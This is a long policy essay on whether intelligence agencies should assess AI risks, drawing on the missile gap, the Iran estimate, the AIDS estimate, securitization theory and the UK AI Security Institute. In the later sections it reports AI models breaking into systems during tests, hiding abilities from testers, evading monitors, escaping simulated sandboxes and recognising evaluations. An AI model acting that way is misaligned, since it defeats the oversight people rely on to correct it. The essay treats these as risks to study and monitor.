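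The new conclusion weakened the case for attacking Iran. In his memoirs, George W. Bush asked how he could have explained bombing the nuclear sites of a country that his own intelligence agencies said had no active weapons programme. This is unusually direct evidence that an estimate restrained a president, although nobody knows whether he would otherwise have ordered an attack. Members of Congress who worried about a war had called for a new estimate, and a defence law for 2007 required one.

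The estimate had drawbacks too. Bush complained that it had a big impact, "and not a good one", because it also weakened his campaign for sanctions. Writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Phillips (2008) argued in *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate* that publishing the estimate had set back efforts to contain Iran. Few people noticed the estimate's footnote explaining that "nuclear weapons program" didn't include Iran's declared uranium enrichment, which worried Bush most. The analysts also thought that Iran had stopped its weapons program because of international pressure, so their findings supported continued pressure more than the headlines suggested. Treverton thinks they should have assessed how worried the government should be about all of Iran's nuclear work. Senior intelligence officials were still repeating the estimate's main findings in 2012.

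### Why some estimates restrained and others alarmed

The estimates that fed the missile race described what the Soviet Union could build, while those that encouraged restraint relied on evidence of what a country had built or stopped doing. Thomas Gates, Eisenhower's last secretary of defence, made this distinction in January 1960, when he explained that forecasts were lower because analysts now looked at what the Soviets intended to do, not what they were able to do. Democrats in the Senate suspected a trick. Governments do need to know what a rival could build, and the low forecasts of the 1960s show the danger of assuming that it won't, but readers misuse these estimates when they treat the number of weapons a rival could build as the number it probably will build.

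It also helped when the analysts' budget didn't depend on their forecasts. The CIA didn't operate missiles, so it could lower its forecasts without losing funding. But independence wasn't enough, because the CIA shared the Air Force's assumptions about Soviet aims and its early numbers were far too high. It corrected them when it got better evidence.

That evidence then had to reach the people who were arguing. Eisenhower's private doubts did little to calm Congress in 1960. Four days after the September 1961 estimate, the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had helped spread the alarm about a missile gap, published its main conclusion. In 2007 the US government itself published the Iran findings. Accurate information led to an agreement in 1972, probably because both sides had satellites, whereas in 1961 the Americans had used their knowledge to expose Soviet weakness.

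### Where the comparison with AI fails

Missiles are much easier to count than AI systems. American analysts thought a force of 500 Soviet ICBMs might require as many as 500,000 construction workers, and they knew the missiles had to be near railways. A satellite can find a large data centre but can't show what the computers inside are doing, and it would miss a stolen model or an improvement in software. A treaty that limited data centres might therefore have the same weakness as the 1972 agreement, which left both sides free to add warheads.

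AI also changes faster than missile forces did. In 1961 analysts assumed that a Soviet launch site would take about a year and a half to build, so an estimate could stay useful for some time. The estimate due at the end of 1959 came out two months late without missing a new generation of missiles. An estimate of a rival's AI could go out of date much sooner, as DeepSeek's quick response to o1 showed.

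Anyone can test a Chinese AI model that its developer has released, which no American could do with a Soviet missile in 1960. An exaggeration as large as the missile gap would therefore be hard to sustain about released models. It could easily happen with unreleased ones, because outsiders know little about them and companies have reasons to boast.

The other big difference is the role of companies. Convair needed the government to buy its missiles, so Lanphier had to convince Washington that the threat was real. Sam Altman's reported warning to intelligence officials in 2017 was a similar sales pitch, but OpenAI and its competitors have since raised enough private money to race without government purchases. Kennedy could have bought fewer missiles once he knew the truth, but chose not to. A president who learned that China was far behind in AI would have no such purchases to cut, and would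 have to persuade or compel companies that are also racing one another.

Mistakes about AI could also do more immediate harm. The imaginary missile gap helped lead the United States to build more missiles than it needed, which was expensive and gave the Soviet Union a reason to build more of its own, but those missiles were never used in war. If a company or an army cuts short its safety tests because it wrongly believes it is behind in AI, people may start using the unsafe system the same week.

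## What intelligence attention can add to work on catastrophic risk

Defenders of intelligence involvement want analysts to study dangers that may have no enemy behind them, as well as threats like the enemy missiles that Cold War analysts could count. They expect this to bring money and staff, the attention of heads of government, access to hidden information, and early warning. The best precedent is an American intelligence estimate on infectious disease from January 2000. It helped bring AIDS to the White House's attention but contributed much less to the billions of dollars in AIDS funding that came three years later.

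### The defenders' case

One-thousandth of the $81.9 billion that intelligence agencies requested for the National Intelligence Program would be about $82 million a year, enough to employ a few hundred specialists on loss of control over AI. The agencies can also bring a danger to the president's attention. A civilian agency can publish an excellent study that no president reads, but intelligence officials brief the president regularly, and a president who hears their warning has to decide whether to act.

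The best of the four arguments is probably that intelligence services can get information others can't. If a laboratory in Shanghai lost control of a model and hid the accident, academics wouldn't know, and an American regulator couldn't demand the records. An intelligence service might intercept a message about it or hear from someone inside. American companies may also tell an agency things they wouldn't publish, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the encryption weaknesses.

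Defenders can point to an established method for early warning. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, propose applying "indications and warning", which intelligence agencies developed to spot an attack before it came. Analysts describe the disaster they fear, work backwards to the events that would probably come before it, and watch for the ones they can observe. During the Cold War, they watched for troop movements and cancelled leave. For AI, they might watch for models that hide their abilities from testers, or groups of agents that communicate through unapproved channels.

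The Institute for Security and Technology, the American think tank that published the proposal, defines loss of control without mentioning any foreign government, so analysts could apply the method to a laboratory in any country. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) had already drawn on counterterrorism, cyber security and pandemic planning to examine how well the US government could detect AI threats, and loss of control was one of its three scenarios.

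### Who wants these assessments, and who objects

Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* makes the most direct case for intelligence assessments of frontier AI. It proposes that technical leaders from the American laboratories meet the government's top intelligence and security officials every week. They would review accidents, near misses and newly discovered abilities, including what the agencies know about Chinese models, and ask what "the most dangerous plausible story" behind these signals might be. Each meeting would produce a classified assessment with the evidence for and against each scenario, the gaps in that evidence, and steps to reduce the risk.

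This would fix a large part of the mandate problem, because the assessment would cover American accidents as well as Chinese ones. It would also mean that companies were present while officials judged their products. A laboratory's technical chief might be frank about a near miss, or might explain it away to people who couldn't check. Since the assessment would be secret, nobody outside could tell which had happened.

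The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sister organisation of the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction, makes a narrower proposal than other supporters. It calls for more intelligence collection on foreign frontier AI, as part of a deterrence strategy that includes offensive cyber capabilities that could discourage rivals from high-risk AI projects. People who fear extinction can have good reasons to want this. But Chinese officials who learned of such collection could reasonably see it as preparation for sabotage, and it would give a president no information about AI accidents in California.

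Critics mostly object to relying on intelligence analysts, and few argue that analysts should leave AI alone. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* accepts that some sensitive company information may be suitable only for the government, but generally prefers public disclosure because outside scientists could use the information to improve their work on alignment and security. This is a serious objection to the claim about access. A secret report on a deceptive model might reach thirty officials, while a public one would reach every researcher able to look for the same fault. The objection is weaker for foreign accidents, because American disclosure rules cannot bind a laboratory in Shanghai.

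Futerman's objection to *Situational Awareness* goes further, because he thinks national security framing itself makes restraint harder. If he is right, more attention from security officials could do harm, though that depends a good deal on how they act. Two documents from late summer 2026 give some idea of this.

### The House committee's warning about imagination

With support from both parties, the House Intelligence Committee published its *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* on 31 August 2026. The commission had concluded in 2004 that the September 11 attacks revealed a failure of imagination. The committee quotes Benjamin Buchanan, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, who testified that AI presents a similar challenge. He said the technology is moving faster than the institutions and the most important evidence is in private companies.

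The committee agrees that AI is urgent, but it doesn't predict an AI disaster on the scale of the 2001 attacks. Its warning that the next 9/11 "might not look like 9/11" covers threats ranging from drones to Chinese hacking. Gizmodo's *The House Intelligence Committee's Latest 9/11 Report Has a Lot (and Nothing)* estimates that about a tenth of the text concerns AI.

Four of the committee's twenty recommendations mention AI, and three of those are about the agencies' own use of it or money for new technology. The fourth, number 11, addresses "Black Swan" risks from advances in AI. A black swan is an event almost nobody expects, but the committee describes terrorists and other rogue actors using AI models to build weapons of mass destruction. American agencies have been trying since 2001 to stop such people from building these weapons. The committee asks the agencies and policymakers to consider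 carefully how to prevent this, and admits there is no single approach. It also wants the agencies to adopt advanced AI faster, with testing, human oversight and protections for civil liberties.

Neither the recommendations nor the committee's discussion of new technologies mentions a model that escapes its developers' control. This is a striking omission for a report about failures of imagination. In July, while the committee was holding hearings, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into another company's systems during a test.

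The review also shows how security attention can spread into ordinary politics. The committee cites public reporting that China and Russia may be stirring up American arguments over new data centres. It calls public concerns about costs legitimate, but worries that foreign influence will prevent compromises that preserve "America's AI edge over China". A town that objects to a data centre because of electricity bills could therefore come to be treated as part of a counterintelligence problem.

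### What national security practitioners believe

Individual officials seem to worry much more about loss of control than the committee's recommendations suggest. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 people, most of them current or former American officials, between 30 April and 15 July.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%, with the middle half of answers from 15% to 75% |
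| Put that chance at 10% or more | 87% |
| Gave an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050 a double-digit chance | One in four |
| Put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept | 61% of those who answered both questions |
| Ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three threats | 72% |
| Ranked people gradually ceding agency to AI among the top three | 39% |

The first and third rows are consistent only if many respondents think AI could operate outside human control without causing a catastrophe. They may have imagined anything from an agent that breaks out of a test to a permanent loss of human power. The 33 percent is therefore a poor estimate of the danger that worries people who fear extinction. The 61 percent also includes people whose estimate equalled their limit. Still, since only a quarter gave catastrophe a chance of at least 10 percent, many of the others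 must think that even a few percent is too much.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample isn't representative. They sent 350 invitations through professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and paid $150 for each completed survey. People who already worry about AI were probably more likely to answer. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the project. Sixteen people answered in interviews, where they may have been more inclined to say what the interviewer wanted to hear.

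The group was still experienced. About 87 percent had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology, says in its *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that the group included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors at the National Security Council. But only 21 percent of those with government experience, about 20 people, had served in an intelligence agency, so the survey reflects the views of people who read intelligence assessments more than those of people who write them.

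Those readers were less eager to race than critics might expect. In a foreword, Reiner and Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, write that the respondents would not prioritize general-purpose, highly autonomous systems and already lean towards caution over speed. Several preferred sharing information with companies over a "Manhattan Project", which they thought would make the government depend on a few firms. Others stressed winning the competition. Overall, 54 percent of respondents expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China.

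The survey's respondents may have become more worried since they answered. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, Tkeshelashvili says that the summer's loss-of-control incidents with frontier models all happened after the survey closed and would surely have influenced the results.

Defenders can fairly conclude that some people in national security would take a good assessment of loss of control seriously. But the respondents said that no institutional mechanism exists for acting on a warning sign of loss of control.

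### The infectious disease estimate of 2000

AIDS shows what an intelligence assessment can do when no rival is behind the danger. In January 2000 the National Intelligence Council, which writes the U.S. intelligence agencies' joint estimates, published *The Global Infectious Disease Threat and Its Implications for the United States*. Its analysts expected new and returning diseases to complicate American and global security over the next twenty years. They thought the most likely course was a decade of deterioration, mainly because of AIDS, followed by limited improvement. The forecast was good, since worldwide AIDS deaths peaked around 2004 and then fell.

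The analysts tied disease to American interests, warning of infections reaching the United States, danger to soldiers abroad, and poverty and instability in the worst-affected African countries. They framed disease as a national concern, but mostly as a risk, with no enemy to defeat.

The sequence of events makes the estimate look very influential, although the links between those events vary greatly in strength. On 10 January 2000 the UN Security Council debated AIDS in Africa, its first session on a health problem as a security threat. In 2003 President Bush announced $15 billion over five years for what became PEPFAR, the American programme against AIDS abroad. The State Department credits PEPFAR with saving about 25 million lives.

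The estimate can't have been the main reason for the Security Council debate. Richard Holbrooke, the American ambassador to the UN, had travelled through southern Africa in December 1999 and came back determined to put AIDS on the council's agenda. He was able to do so in January because the United States held the presidency that month. Officials may have seen drafts of the estimate by then, but the public had not.

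Its influence in Washington is easier to trace. Barton Gellman reported in the *Washington Post* that April that the Clinton administration had designated AIDS a threat to national security and brought in the National Security Council, which had never dealt with an infectious disease. He attributed this in good part to the estimate. The administration also asked Congress to double spending on AIDS abroad, to $254 million. Trent Lott, the Republican leader in the Senate, rejected the securitizing move, saying he didn't see AIDS as a threat to national security and suggesting that Clinton was appealing to "certain groups". In July Congress nevertheless passed a law on AIDS relief whose findings cite the estimate's forecast that disease could cut national income in some African countries by 20 percent or more by 2010. Most of the recent decisions on AI lack this kind of written link between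 a warning and a measure.

The link to the $15 billion is much weaker. By 2003 Bush had replaced Clinton, and treating millions of Africans had become affordable. A year's treatment cost more than $10,000 per patient in 2000, but in 2001 an Indian manufacturer offered the drugs for about $350. Evangelical Christians, including Lott's conservative colleague Jesse Helms, had also joined activists and doctors in taking up the cause. When Bush announced the programme, he called it "a work of mercy". The estimate and the intelligence council's 2002 follow-up on AIDS in five large countries probably didn't produce the money, but they helped make the disease a respectable concern for security officials, which may have protected the money from objections.

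An earlier warning makes the estimate's influence look even smaller. In July 2000 Gellman reported that a secret 1991 intelligence memorandum had forecast 45 million HIV infections by the end of the decade. By UN figures, about 53 million people had been infected by then, so the forecast was close but too low. Officials were mostly indifferent to the memorandum. Two similar warnings from the same agencies had very different effects, and the main differences in 2000 were a much larger epidemic, an ambassador who cared and a White House willing to listen.

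### Elbe's balance of gains and harms

*Should HIV/AIDS Be Securitized?* (2006), by the political scientist Stefan Elbe, examined whether treating AIDS as a security matter had been a good idea. Elbe accepted that it could bring badly needed attention and money to a disease killing millions of poor people. But security language moves the response away from civil society and towards armies and intelligence agencies, which can override the civil liberties of people living with HIV.

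Elbe's other worries concerned the logic of threat and defence:

- **Narrow interest:** Governments would help other countries only as far as it served their own security.
- **Soldiers and elites first:** States could give priority to the people who maintain security, leaving ordinary patients behind.
- **Stigma:** Describing the illness as an overwhelming threat would undermine efforts to have people with HIV treated normally.

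Some evidence already supported the worry about soldiers when Elbe wrote. The Security Council's main resolution on AIDS, in July 2000, dealt largely with testing and education for peacekeepers, partly because of a belief that soldiers had far higher infection rates than civilians. In 2006, the researchers Tony Barnett and Gwyn Prins went back to the sources and found that many such claims rested on very thin evidence and had spread through repetition. PEPFAR's money, however, went mostly to ordinary patients, perhaps because Bush and the program's religious supporters thought of it as charity.

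The estimate is harder to blame for the treatment of people with HIV. The United States had barred most foreigners with the virus since 1987 and kept the ban until 2010. The ban was thirteen years older than the estimate, so security language can't have caused it, though such language may have made it harder to repeal.

Elbe thought securitization theory couldn't settle the dilemma, but that people who knew the theory could link AIDS to security in less harmful ways. For AI, the worry about narrow interest seems the most relevant. A government that funds safety research out of fear of China may cut the funding if China falls behind, even though its own models would be no safer. The equivalent of treating soldiers with AIDS first would be to secure military AI and leave hospitals and schools with whatever the market provides.

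AIDS was also an easier case for the defenders in that American attention to the disease gave no country a reason to race, since none could gain an advantage by spreading HIV faster than its rivals. A government that pays more attention to AI, by contrast, may decide to control it, build it first, or both.

### Where the benefits run out

An intelligence service that gives more attention to AI can easily end up focusing on foreign misuse. The House committee notes that more than 60 percent of articles in the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary prepared for the president, draw at least partly on Section 702, which lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad. Analysts who depend on that material will naturally have more to report about engineers in Hangzhou than in San Francisco. The survey's respondents also put misuse by adversaries first. Misuse deserves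 attention, and the Five Eyes statement on cyberattacks was useful, but a service could double its work on AI without adding any analysts who study loss of control.

Money won't help much if the agencies can't find people who understand the models. Survey respondents complained of a "lack of technical expertise among senior officials" and of a government that depends on vendors it can't check. Cybersecurity Dive highlighted the finding that the government can't verify what frontier laboratories say about their models, along with the fear that companies could capture the officials who are supposed to oversee them. Access is also less useful without expertise, because a company may share every test result in good faith, but an analyst who can't interpret the results will have to ask the company what they mean.

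The House committee mentions a recent downsizing among intelligence officers and suggests a reserve of former officers for emergencies. Such a reserve would help more with a forgotten region than with AI, because an officer who left in 2020 might know Yemen well but would have no experience with today's models.

Even a correct warning may change nothing. In May 2026 the terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman, in *Twenty-Five Years After 9/11*, told the House committee that the August 2001 brief, which said Osama bin Laden was determined to strike the United States, was the thirty-sixth such warning. He therefore doubts that 9/11 was fundamentally an intelligence failure. If he is right, the usual lesson for AI, that the government needs more warnings, is wrong.

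False alarms make this worse. Suppose a serious loss of control has a 1 percent chance of developing in any month, and a warning system catches 80 percent of real cases but raises a false alarm in 5 percent of ordinary months. Over 1,000 months it would sound about 58 times, and only eight of the alarms would be real. After six or seven false alarms, officials would be tempted to ignore the next one, although a one in seven chance of disaster would justify considerable disruption.

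AI has already drawn many public warnings. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, notes that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. In September a top Pentagon official pushed back against fears about AI days after an Anthropic researcher's public warning, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026). An intelligence assessment would carry more weight with such an official than a researcher's statement, and the 2007 estimate on Iran shows that an assessment can restrain even a reluctant president. But that estimate informed a decision the president was already considering, and nobody in Washington has yet said what finding about an AI model would make the government stop its release.

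Analysts may also stop giving warnings that their superiors don't want. The House committee recalls that after al-Qaeda bombed the destroyer USS *Cole* in 2000, analysts stopped distributing written reports about who was responsible. CIA analysts presumed that the government didn't want reports that might limit the president's options. Analysts who conclude that an American laboratory is losing control of its models would face similar pressure, particularly while their director also runs the president's AI policy.

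## When security treatment is justified, and how assessments could avoid fuelling rivalry

Intelligence attention can help with a shared danger or distort it, so governments need a way to decide when to treat a danger as a security matter. Securitization theorists disagree about how to decide this. By the most detailed criteria available, the case for exceptional measures is stronger for loss of control of AI than for a rival's lead in it, though neither clearly meets every condition today. Analysts can also write and share assessments in ways less likely to feed a race. Britain offers a partial test, because it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025.

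### Why some theorists want less security

Wæver's preference for desecuritization grew out of the Cold War. Communist governments in Eastern Europe treated most contact with the West as a danger to their survival, which gave them an excuse to suppress it. The West German chancellor Willy Brandt and other supporters of détente tried to remove that excuse by making the regimes feel safer, which they thought would leave more room for ordinary politics. Wæver summed up the aim as "less security, more politics!" and thought the policy had probably helped soften the regimes that collapsed in 1989. An equivalent for AI might be an American promise not to use a technological lead to bring down the Chinese government, though Chinese leaders would need some reason to believe it.

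Wæver objected when politicians began calling pollution a security threat. Security policy traditionally deals with a contest of wills, but nobody damages the climate in order to defeat someone else. The label also leads people to expect the state to defend them, and to look abroad for the cause of a problem they contribute to themselves. He accepted that it can mobilise people, but thought it often mobilises them for the wrong kind of response. His preference for avoiding the label was not an absolute rule. E-IR's *Conceptualizing Security* quotes the Copenhagen School as calling desecuritization preferable only "in the abstract".

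The political scientist Daniel Deudney made a fuller case in 1990, and shortened it a year later for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He described four differences between environmental damage and the organised violence that national security institutions exist to prevent:

- **Kind of harm:** Disease and accidents kill people too, but nobody calls them threats to national security.
- **Source:** The people who cause pollution and the people who suffer from it often live in the same country.
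- **Intention:** Governments plan wars, while environmental damage is mostly a side effect of other activities.
- **Organisation:** Armies are secretive and centralised, but protecting the environment requires farmers, builders and factory owners to change their everyday work.

Deudney also doubted that environmentalists could rouse the urgency people feel in war without rousing war's other emotions. People mobilised for a crisis soon lose patience, and crash solutions are often bad, such as the American synthetic fuel programme proposed during the 1970s energy crisis. National feeling might also make Americans angrier about deforestation in Brazil than about deforestation at home.

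Most of Deudney's argument applies well to loss of control. Developers don't want it to happen, it could begin in any country, and it is easier to resent a Chinese laboratory than to inspect one at home in the United States. His point about organisation applies less well, because only a few companies train frontier models. A government can reach them without changing the habits of millions of people, and they have good reason to keep some things secret, such as their model weights. A model that hides its actions from its overseers would also resemble an opponent more than carbon dioxide does.

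There is some evidence that a milder label than "security" can work better. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Greening of National Security?* reports Marc Levy's view that the American response to ozone depletion may have been so effective because people saw the depletion as a problem of public health and chemical hazards. Levy thought a security alarm might have drawn more attention to the costs of acting. Cheap substitutes for the chemicals surely helped too. Lewis-Jones, writing about nuclear weapons, seems to disagree, arguing that states will put humanity's survival first only if they see it as a national security interest. Both could be right if officials can explain why a shared danger matters to their country without presenting that danger as an enemy.

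### Two AI dangers under Floyd's criteria

A general preference for less security doesn't tell a government what to do about a real danger. In *The morality of security*, Floyd, Loader and colleagues (2022) debate a theory of just securitization that Floyd modelled on the rules for a just war. The criminologist Ian Loader notes that critics of securitization usually assume officials have overreacted, without showing how to tell whether they have. Floyd holds that emergency measures are sometimes permissible, for example against a highly lethal epidemic, and sets five conditions for starting them.

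Floyd holds that securitization involves measures that most reasonable people would ordinarily reject, so the test has to be applied to a specific measure in each case. If the threat is loss of control, for example, a government might halt work on a dangerous model without the usual hearings. If the threat is a rival's lead, it might start a secret crash programme and exempt favoured companies from safety rules.

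| Condition | Halting a model that may escape control | Crash programme against a rival's lead |
|---|---|---|
| **Just reason:** a real and sufficiently probable threat to survival or essential character | Plausible for a particular model, less clear for frontier AI in general | Weak without good evidence of hostile intent |
| **Just referent:** something that meets basic human needs | Yes, human beings | Only if the state is a democracy |
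| **Right intention:** a sincere aim of protecting it | Depends on who is acting | Depends on who is acting |
| **Proportionality:** more expected good than harm | Probably, if the order is narrow | Doubtful |
| **Chance of success:** better than less harmful options | Good in an emergency, otherwise unclear | Doubtful, because the rival can respond |

Floyd judges a threat on the evidence available at the time. OpenAI's models have already broken into another company's systems during a test, but that doesn't establish that a model could end civilisation. A model that had copied itself beyond its developers' reach and was resisting attempts to stop it would be much stronger evidence. A Chinese lead in AI would be only an ability, so it wouldn't qualify as an existential threat by itself. It could qualify if there were good evidence that China could and would use it to turn a democracy into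 a dictatorship, which Floyd counts as an existential threat.

In a master's thesis, Rataj objects that the security dilemma makes a rival's abilities and intentions too uncertain to support Floyd's distinction between real and imagined threats. The objection seems too strong as a general rule, because American satellites eventually provided a good count of Soviet missiles. But it's a fair warning about predictions of what China would do with superintelligence.

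Floyd argues that among states only democracies meet the second condition, because only they protect people's autonomy. The United States could therefore justly defend itself against a dangerous Chinese lead, but the Chinese state could not do the same against an American one, although people in China would still deserve protection. Chinese officials have no reason to accept this rule, and it could encourage American officials to race by making them feel justified. Floyd does require a state to respect the needs of outsiders, which counts against a reckless American programme. Loss of control over AI avoids most of this difficulty because it endangers people in every country.

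Sincerity is hard to judge in either case, since companies can profit from warnings about both dangers. One useful check is whether they still support the measure when it costs them money.

The two cases differ most clearly on proportionality, because Floyd counts only the good named in the just cause. A government can't justify a crash programme by adding the profits and economic growth it expects from winning. Suppose the programme would cut the chance of domination by a rival from 5 percent to 2, but the haste would raise the chance of losing control from 10 percent to 15. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the programme makes the country less safe. Halting one dangerous model also does harm, such as delaying medical research, but that harm is smaller and easier to reverse.

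To meet the last condition, a government must compare the measure with milder ones. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think that many AI policies need no securitization, but that a system to register, monitor and control every model above a certain capability probably would need it. The US government has hardly tried milder measures. Trump revoked the reporting duties in Biden's order, and the October 2026 accord is voluntary, so the government can't yet claim that ordinary regulation has failed.

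In *When Is Securitization Morally Required?* (2024), Floyd argues that securitization may be permissible when it looks like the best option, but that a government has a duty to securitize only after less harmful options have failed. The exception is a danger that leaves no time to try them, such as incoming missiles. An AI model spreading through outside computers might be a similar case, but a forecast that China will lead in 2030 leaves time to try other options.

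Floyd also sets rules for what happens after an emergency begins. Officials should aim only at the threat that justified the measures, do as little harm as possible and respect basic rights. They must stop once the threat has gone. This last rule is difficult to apply to loss of control, which has no clear end. It would partly help if emergency orders expired after perhaps 90 days unless officials produced new evidence.

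### Less dangerous ways to write and share an assessment

Analysts and their superiors can choose how to describe a danger and who hears about it, though analysts can't control what China does or how a president reacts.

The easiest change is to use risk-based wording, which describes the conditions that could cause harm instead of an enemy to defeat. This could weaken the critics' first link, and perhaps the second, since readers would have less reason to demand exceptional measures. The 2000 estimate on infectious disease is an encouraging precedent, though countries had nothing to race for in the case of AIDS. The word counts by Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells can't show whether milder wording changes what readers do.

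Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also warn that risk-based wording can spread a vague and lasting sense of insecurity, until people accept constant monitoring as normal. Such wording can also mislead, as when a foreign spy steals a model and an analyst mentions only "weak security conditions". Floyd separates threats that someone intends, threats that people cause through ignorance or neglect, and threats with no human cause. These categories are a better guide than a blanket preference for milder language, and an analyst could state which one each AI danger belongs to. Theft by a foreign service is intended, while a laboratory that skips a safety test and loses control of its model has been negligent, whatever country it is in.

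Assessing shared hazards and rivals' capabilities in separate papers would weaken the first link more reliably. Both the 2025 threat assessment and the CIA's 1984 paper on nuclear winter are organised around adversaries, which left less room for shared dangers. A separate paper on loss of control would require analysts to cover accidents at home and abroad, and readers could accept its findings without accepting any view of China.

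Writing separate papers on China and on shared hazards also has drawbacks. An accident in a Chinese laboratory belongs in both, and each team might leave it to the other. Busy officials might read the paper on China and ignore the one on hazards, much as officials ignored the 1991 warning about AIDS. American law also limits what intelligence agencies can collect on companies at home, for good reasons. A civilian institute could write the hazards paper, with intelligence analysts contributing what they know about foreign accidents.

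Publishing a version of the assessment that states how confident analysts are would mainly weaken the second link, because politicians and companies would find it harder to exaggerate. Secrecy helped the belief in a missile gap survive. The 2007 estimate on Iran had much of its influence because it was published. These cases support publication more than confidence ratings, because new information also changed the judgements.

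Confidence ratings could still be useful. If analysts told a president they had low confidence in their estimate of China's plans, the president would have a reason to look for better evidence before starting an irreversible programme. Such a rating beside the 2026 threat assessment's claim about first-mover advantage would have helped readers.

Publication can expose sources. If analysts described an accident that only a few people in a Shanghai laboratory knew about, China might find the informant or change how its engineers communicate. Details of how a model escaped could also help someone repeat the escape. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods for a similar reason when they disclosed weaknesses in encryption. Analysts can often publish a judgement without the evidence, but then outsiders have to take the judgement on trust. Even an accurate public report can provoke a rival, as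 Washington's announcement of Soviet weakness did in 1961.

Sharing findings with allies would open an assessment to review by analysts who have different sources and less to gain from an American programme. But close allies may share the same assumptions, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely. Sharing would also do little to weaken the third and fourth links, because China would still have to guess what the allies were telling one another.

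Sharing information with a rival could weaken both links, depending on what a government shares. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, sharing information about capabilities can backfire when the two states' capabilities are close. Sharing information about hazards is less likely to backfire. In 1962 the American official John McNaughton publicly described the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, partly so that the Soviet Union would adopt similar ones. Locks on Soviet weapons would protect Americans from an accident without making Soviet missiles more accurate.

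With AI, it is harder to separate hazards from capabilities. A warning that a certain training method makes models deceptive would help both countries, but a full explanation might also show how to build a more capable model. The Americans could share the warning signs and the remedy through the new incident channel but withhold the training method. They could also begin with accidents in their own laboratories, though the companies involved would probably object. Reporting those accidents would expose no spies in China and would give Chinese officials some reason to reciprocate.

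### A security label in Britain

Britain's AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier models within the government's science and technology department, offers some evidence of what a security label does to public research. The government launched it in November 2023 with the aim, according to eWeek, to "explore all the risks". In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute at a security conference in Munich. The government announced that protecting national security and protecting citizens from crime would become founding principles of its approach to AI.

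Meyer (2025) describes the institute's earlier remit, and Kyle (2025) set out the new one in a letter to a parliamentary committee. Together with the launch documents and the 2025 announcement, they give this comparison:

| Subject | Remit in 2023 | Remit announced in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Not among Kyle's examples |
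| Bias | Yes, as a secondary concern | No |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not singled out | Yes, with a new team on criminal misuse |

The institute would also work more closely with the Defence Ministry's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. In the written statement *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle spoke of the democratic world keeping its "leadership in AI", which is the language of national competition.

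Kyle insisted that the work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start, according to Fortune (2025). Hogarth had a point, because in 2023 the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, advised the task force that became the institute. But dropping the focus on bias was a real change. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, among the critics. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* also warned that the defence partnership would encourage military use of unreliable models.

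The government promised in its announcement, quoted by Computer Weekly, that the institute would study the most serious risks. The institute's work still covered loss of control. In April 2025, two months after the renaming, it published RepliBench, a set of tests for whether AI agents could copy themselves without human help. That July it announced the Alignment Project, with more than £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under human control.

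The institute was still publishing such work in December 2026, when *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that frontier models can solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which overseers read for signs of trouble. The models have also become better at controlling what that reasoning shows when asked to. When researchers told recent models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, they more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. In one alignment test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be under evaluation, which makes its good behaviour in the test less reassuring. A government that wanted to hide the control problem would be unlikely to have published the paper.

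The institute's other December report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, is closer to what the institute's new name suggests. In every completed run, the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute also disclosed that the task was easier because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access. Readers can therefore see how serious the result is without mistaking it for proof that any real company's network would be as easy to break into.

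Publishing reports like these has some drawbacks. News that breaking into a network is cheap may interest criminals as much as defenders, and it might prompt a foreign military to get similar models. But the institute describes the danger as what the models can do, regardless of who owns them, and both models are American. This is much closer to risk-based framing than most of the American threat assessments are.

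The institute continued its public work on loss of control after adopting the security label, but dropped its work on bias. The label may not have caused either outcome. The renaming came days after the American vice president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that he wanted to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The word "security" may have helped the institute continue research that had become less fashionable under its old name. Nobody can tell what it would have published under that name, and outsiders can't see what it now reports only to ministers and AI companies.

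The institute also has advantages over an intelligence agency. Its researchers can test a model and publish the result without exposing a spy. They don't have to estimate what Chinese leaders intend, and companies give them access partly because they aren't a regulator or a police force. Britain itself is a minor competitor in frontier AI, so its ministers have less reason than American officials to respond to a warning by racing. A closer test would be a published paper on loss of control from an agency such as the CIA that covered American laboratories as frankly as Chinese ones.
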